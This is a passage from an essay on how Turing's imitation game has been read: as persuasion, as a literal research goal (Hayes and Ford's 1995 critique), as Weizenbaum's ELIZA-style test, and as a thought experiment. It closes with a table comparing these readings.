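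People who read the paper as persuasion can also cite Turing's phrase "recitations tending to produce belief", though he used it for two particular paragraphs and not for the imitation game. One compares a mind to an atomic pile, and the other compares it to an onion. In the second, Turing observed that we can explain some operations of the mind in purely mechanical terms, but we then say that these are not the real mind, only a skin that we must strip off to find it. Underneath is another skin to strip off, and so on. Turing asked whether we would ever come to the real mind this way, or only to a last skin with nothing in it, in which case the whole mind is mechanical.

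The onion analogy makes the mechanical view easier to imagine but gives no reason to think that the last skin is empty, and Turing admitted that neither paragraph was a convincing argument. Gonçalves takes this as a sign that Turing knew he was engaged in propaganda. But in the next sentence Turing said that the only really satisfactory support would come from doing the experiment at the end of the century. He was telling readers which parts of his case were meant to persuade them and what would count as evidence, which would be odd in a paper that was only propaganda.

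### The criticism of 1995

The most literal reading of Turing's proposal came from Hayes and Ford, two AI researchers who wanted their field to abandon it. In *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, they set out to "take Turing seriously", by which they meant treating the imitation game as a definite goal for a research programme. They got some details wrong, giving each conversation 10 minutes and requiring the machine to succeed 70 per cent of the time, where Turing's forecast had five minutes and 30 per cent.

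Hayes and Ford's main criticism of the design was that the test succeeds by finding no difference. Psychology students learn early to avoid such experiments, because they cannot know whether they would have found a difference by looking harder. If a machine passes, Hayes and Ford argued, either it is intelligent or the judge was not clever enough to ask the right questions. They complained that the rules do not specify who the judge should be, although the result depends on the judge.

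This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to show that people and machines are indistinguishable. It is a smaller problem for Turing's forecast, which specified an average interrogator and a measurable rate. Experimenters can establish that interrogators are right less than 70 per cent of the time without claiming that no difference exists. But that result would not show whether a cleverer interrogator would have caught the machine.

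Hayes and Ford also held that the game can detect only complete success, so it cannot measure progress. They imagined a man who fails to seem feminine in 10 per cent of what he says, and argued that he would almost always lose. But how often he loses depends on the length of the game. If each remark independently has a 10 per cent chance of giving him away, he gets through five remarks undetected 59 per cent of the time, but 20 remarks only 12 per cent of the time. A long game therefore comes close to detecting only complete success, but a short one can separate better players from worse ones, as the San Diego games did.

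Hayes and Ford also objected to what the game rewards. Studies had found that American women used a wider range of colour words than men, and might say "crimson" or "scarlet" where a man would say "red". The woman could expose a man by challenging him to a debate about colours, so he would have to know about this difference and plan around it. A machine would similarly have to think constantly about the impression it was making, so Hayes and Ford concluded that the test calls for "an artificial con artist" rather than an artificial intelligence. Sterrett values the game for the same self-monitoring, which she considers a sign of intelligence, so they disagree about which abilities are worth testing.

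Hayes and Ford compared pursuing the test as a goal for AI to trying to build an aeroplane that observers could not tell from a bird. For centuries, inventors copied birds' wings, tails and even beaks. The Wright brothers succeeded by treating lift, stability and control as separate problems and solving them with devices that no bird has. Hayes and Ford thought that AI had similarly produced useful tools, such as expert systems and the software hidden in cameras and cars, and that people called these tools failures only because they did not resemble a human mind. Researchers in fields such as computer vision had come to feel that their work was not AI.

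Hayes and Ford were right that a useful machine need not pass for a person, and developers still have to make a language model less helpful before it plays the imitation game well. But the comparison with flight now looks wrong in one respect, because language models acquired much of their ability by learning to predict what people write, which is a kind of imitation. Hayes and Ford had also thought that human conversation might always be beyond computers.

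Hayes and Ford ended their paper with a more sympathetic reading of the test. They suspected that Turing, who was gay at a time when British law made homosexual acts a crime, chose the theme of gender because he wanted the test to be about what it means to be human. If so, they wrote, people need not reject it as an ultimate goal. They mentioned his prosecution, which came in 1952 and so cannot explain a paper of 1950, though he had lived with the danger of it for years. On this reading, the test is much closer to a thought experiment than to the engineering target they had spent most of the paper attacking.

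### Weizenbaum's version of the test

*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* replies that Hayes and Ford were criticising someone else's test. Gonçalves traces that test to Joseph Weizenbaum, the American computer scientist who built ELIZA. In 1962 Weizenbaum published "How to Make a Computer *Appear* Intelligent". ELIZA, which followed in 1966, could not learn and used scripted prompts to keep people talking. Weizenbaum described the experiment as a "striking form of Turing's test".

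Turing asked whether a machine could learn enough to hold its own in conversation, whereas Weizenbaum wanted to know how little a machine could do and still have people credit it with intelligence. Gonçalves notes that Weizenbaum had his main result within four years, while Turing expected to wait fifty. The Loebner contests later rewarded programmes like Weizenbaum's, and Hayes and Ford gave their paper in 1995, when the contests were at their most prominent. Gonçalves therefore calls Hayes and Ford's reading of the test anachronistic.

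The history is right about the contests. In *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, Shieber (1993) reported on the first contest and concluded that it had no clear purpose, its design prevented any useful outcome, and the technology of the time made such a competition inappropriate. Hayes and Ford were also referring to the contests when they complained that a winning programme was designed to mistype words and then correct them at human speed. They and Gonçalves agree that such tricks should not be central to AI.

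But Weizenbaum cannot be the only source of the practical reading. In the early 1960s, before ELIZA, Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman wrote in their collection *Computers and Thought* that Turing "proposes an experiment" for comparing the behaviour of machines and people without prejudice. They thought the experiment had flaws but was the best anyone had proposed. Gonçalves quotes this but concludes that none of the early AI researchers took the experiment literally. That may be true in the sense that none of them planned to run it. Marvin Minsky, for example, valued Turing's paper in 1967 for its answers to objections, and said in 2013 that Turing had never intended the test as the way to decide whether a machine was really intelligent. But the practical reading was available from the start in Turing's paper.

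Gonçalves's reply also leaves some criticisms unresolved. Hayes and Ford called the test circular because it measures a human conversational competence that nobody can define except as the ability to pass. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* answers that the demand for human language came from Jefferson and Polanyi. This explains why Turing chose conversation, but not what success in it is supposed to measure.

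### Which readings can hold together

The *Mind* paper uses the game for several purposes, and what a real trial would add may depend on the purpose.

| Pages | What Turing describes | What a real trial would add |
|---|---|---|
| 433–434 | A man pretends to be a woman | How often he succeeds |
| 434 | A machine takes the man's place | The answer to the question that replaces "Can machines think?" |
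| 441 | A computer mimics another discrete-state machine | Nothing, because universality guarantees the result |
| 442 | An average interrogator questions the players for five minutes | Whether the forecast is true |
| 446 | A machine defends its sonnet | Whether a machine can do it, but not what its answers would prove |
| 451–452 | A computer mimics a differential analyser | Very little, because the example only illustrates a principle |
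| 455 | People do the experiment at the end of the century | The support that Turing said he lacked |

The claim that Turing can only have meant the test as a thought experiment should be given up, because it conflicts with pages 442 and 455. But he did use the game as a thought experiment when he answered objections. His argument on page 446 only required Jefferson to consider what he would say if a machine could discuss Mr Pickwick, and whether he could deny that it understood the sonnet without also doubting the people he examined. Using the game this way is compatible with actually running the test later, as Mach allowed.

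Copeland and Gonçalves disagree about the man-woman game on pages 433 and 434, but their accounts are compatible. Even without figures, the game can remind readers that people sometimes pass for what they are not. Its results can also provide the baseline for the machine that Turing's wording requires.

Hayes and Ford's reading only partly conflicts with Gonçalves's. Turing proposed research leading up to the experiment, so Hayes and Ford were right to find a practical goal in his paper. But he meant success in the game as evidence for his view about machines, and he hoped to achieve it with a machine that learns. He did not ask researchers to try to pass by whatever means worked, and most of Hayes and Ford's complaints are about what happens when researchers do that.

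Gandy's account is compatible with all of these readings unless "propaganda" means that Turing did not believe what he wrote. Galileo also wrote to persuade, and that does not weaken his argument about the stones. The persuasive reading is a problem only when people use it to excuse Turing from explaining why success in the game should count as thinking. A trial cannot explain this either. It can show how often interrogators take a machine for the human, but someone who shares Jefferson's doubts can accept the figure and still ask what it has to do with thought.
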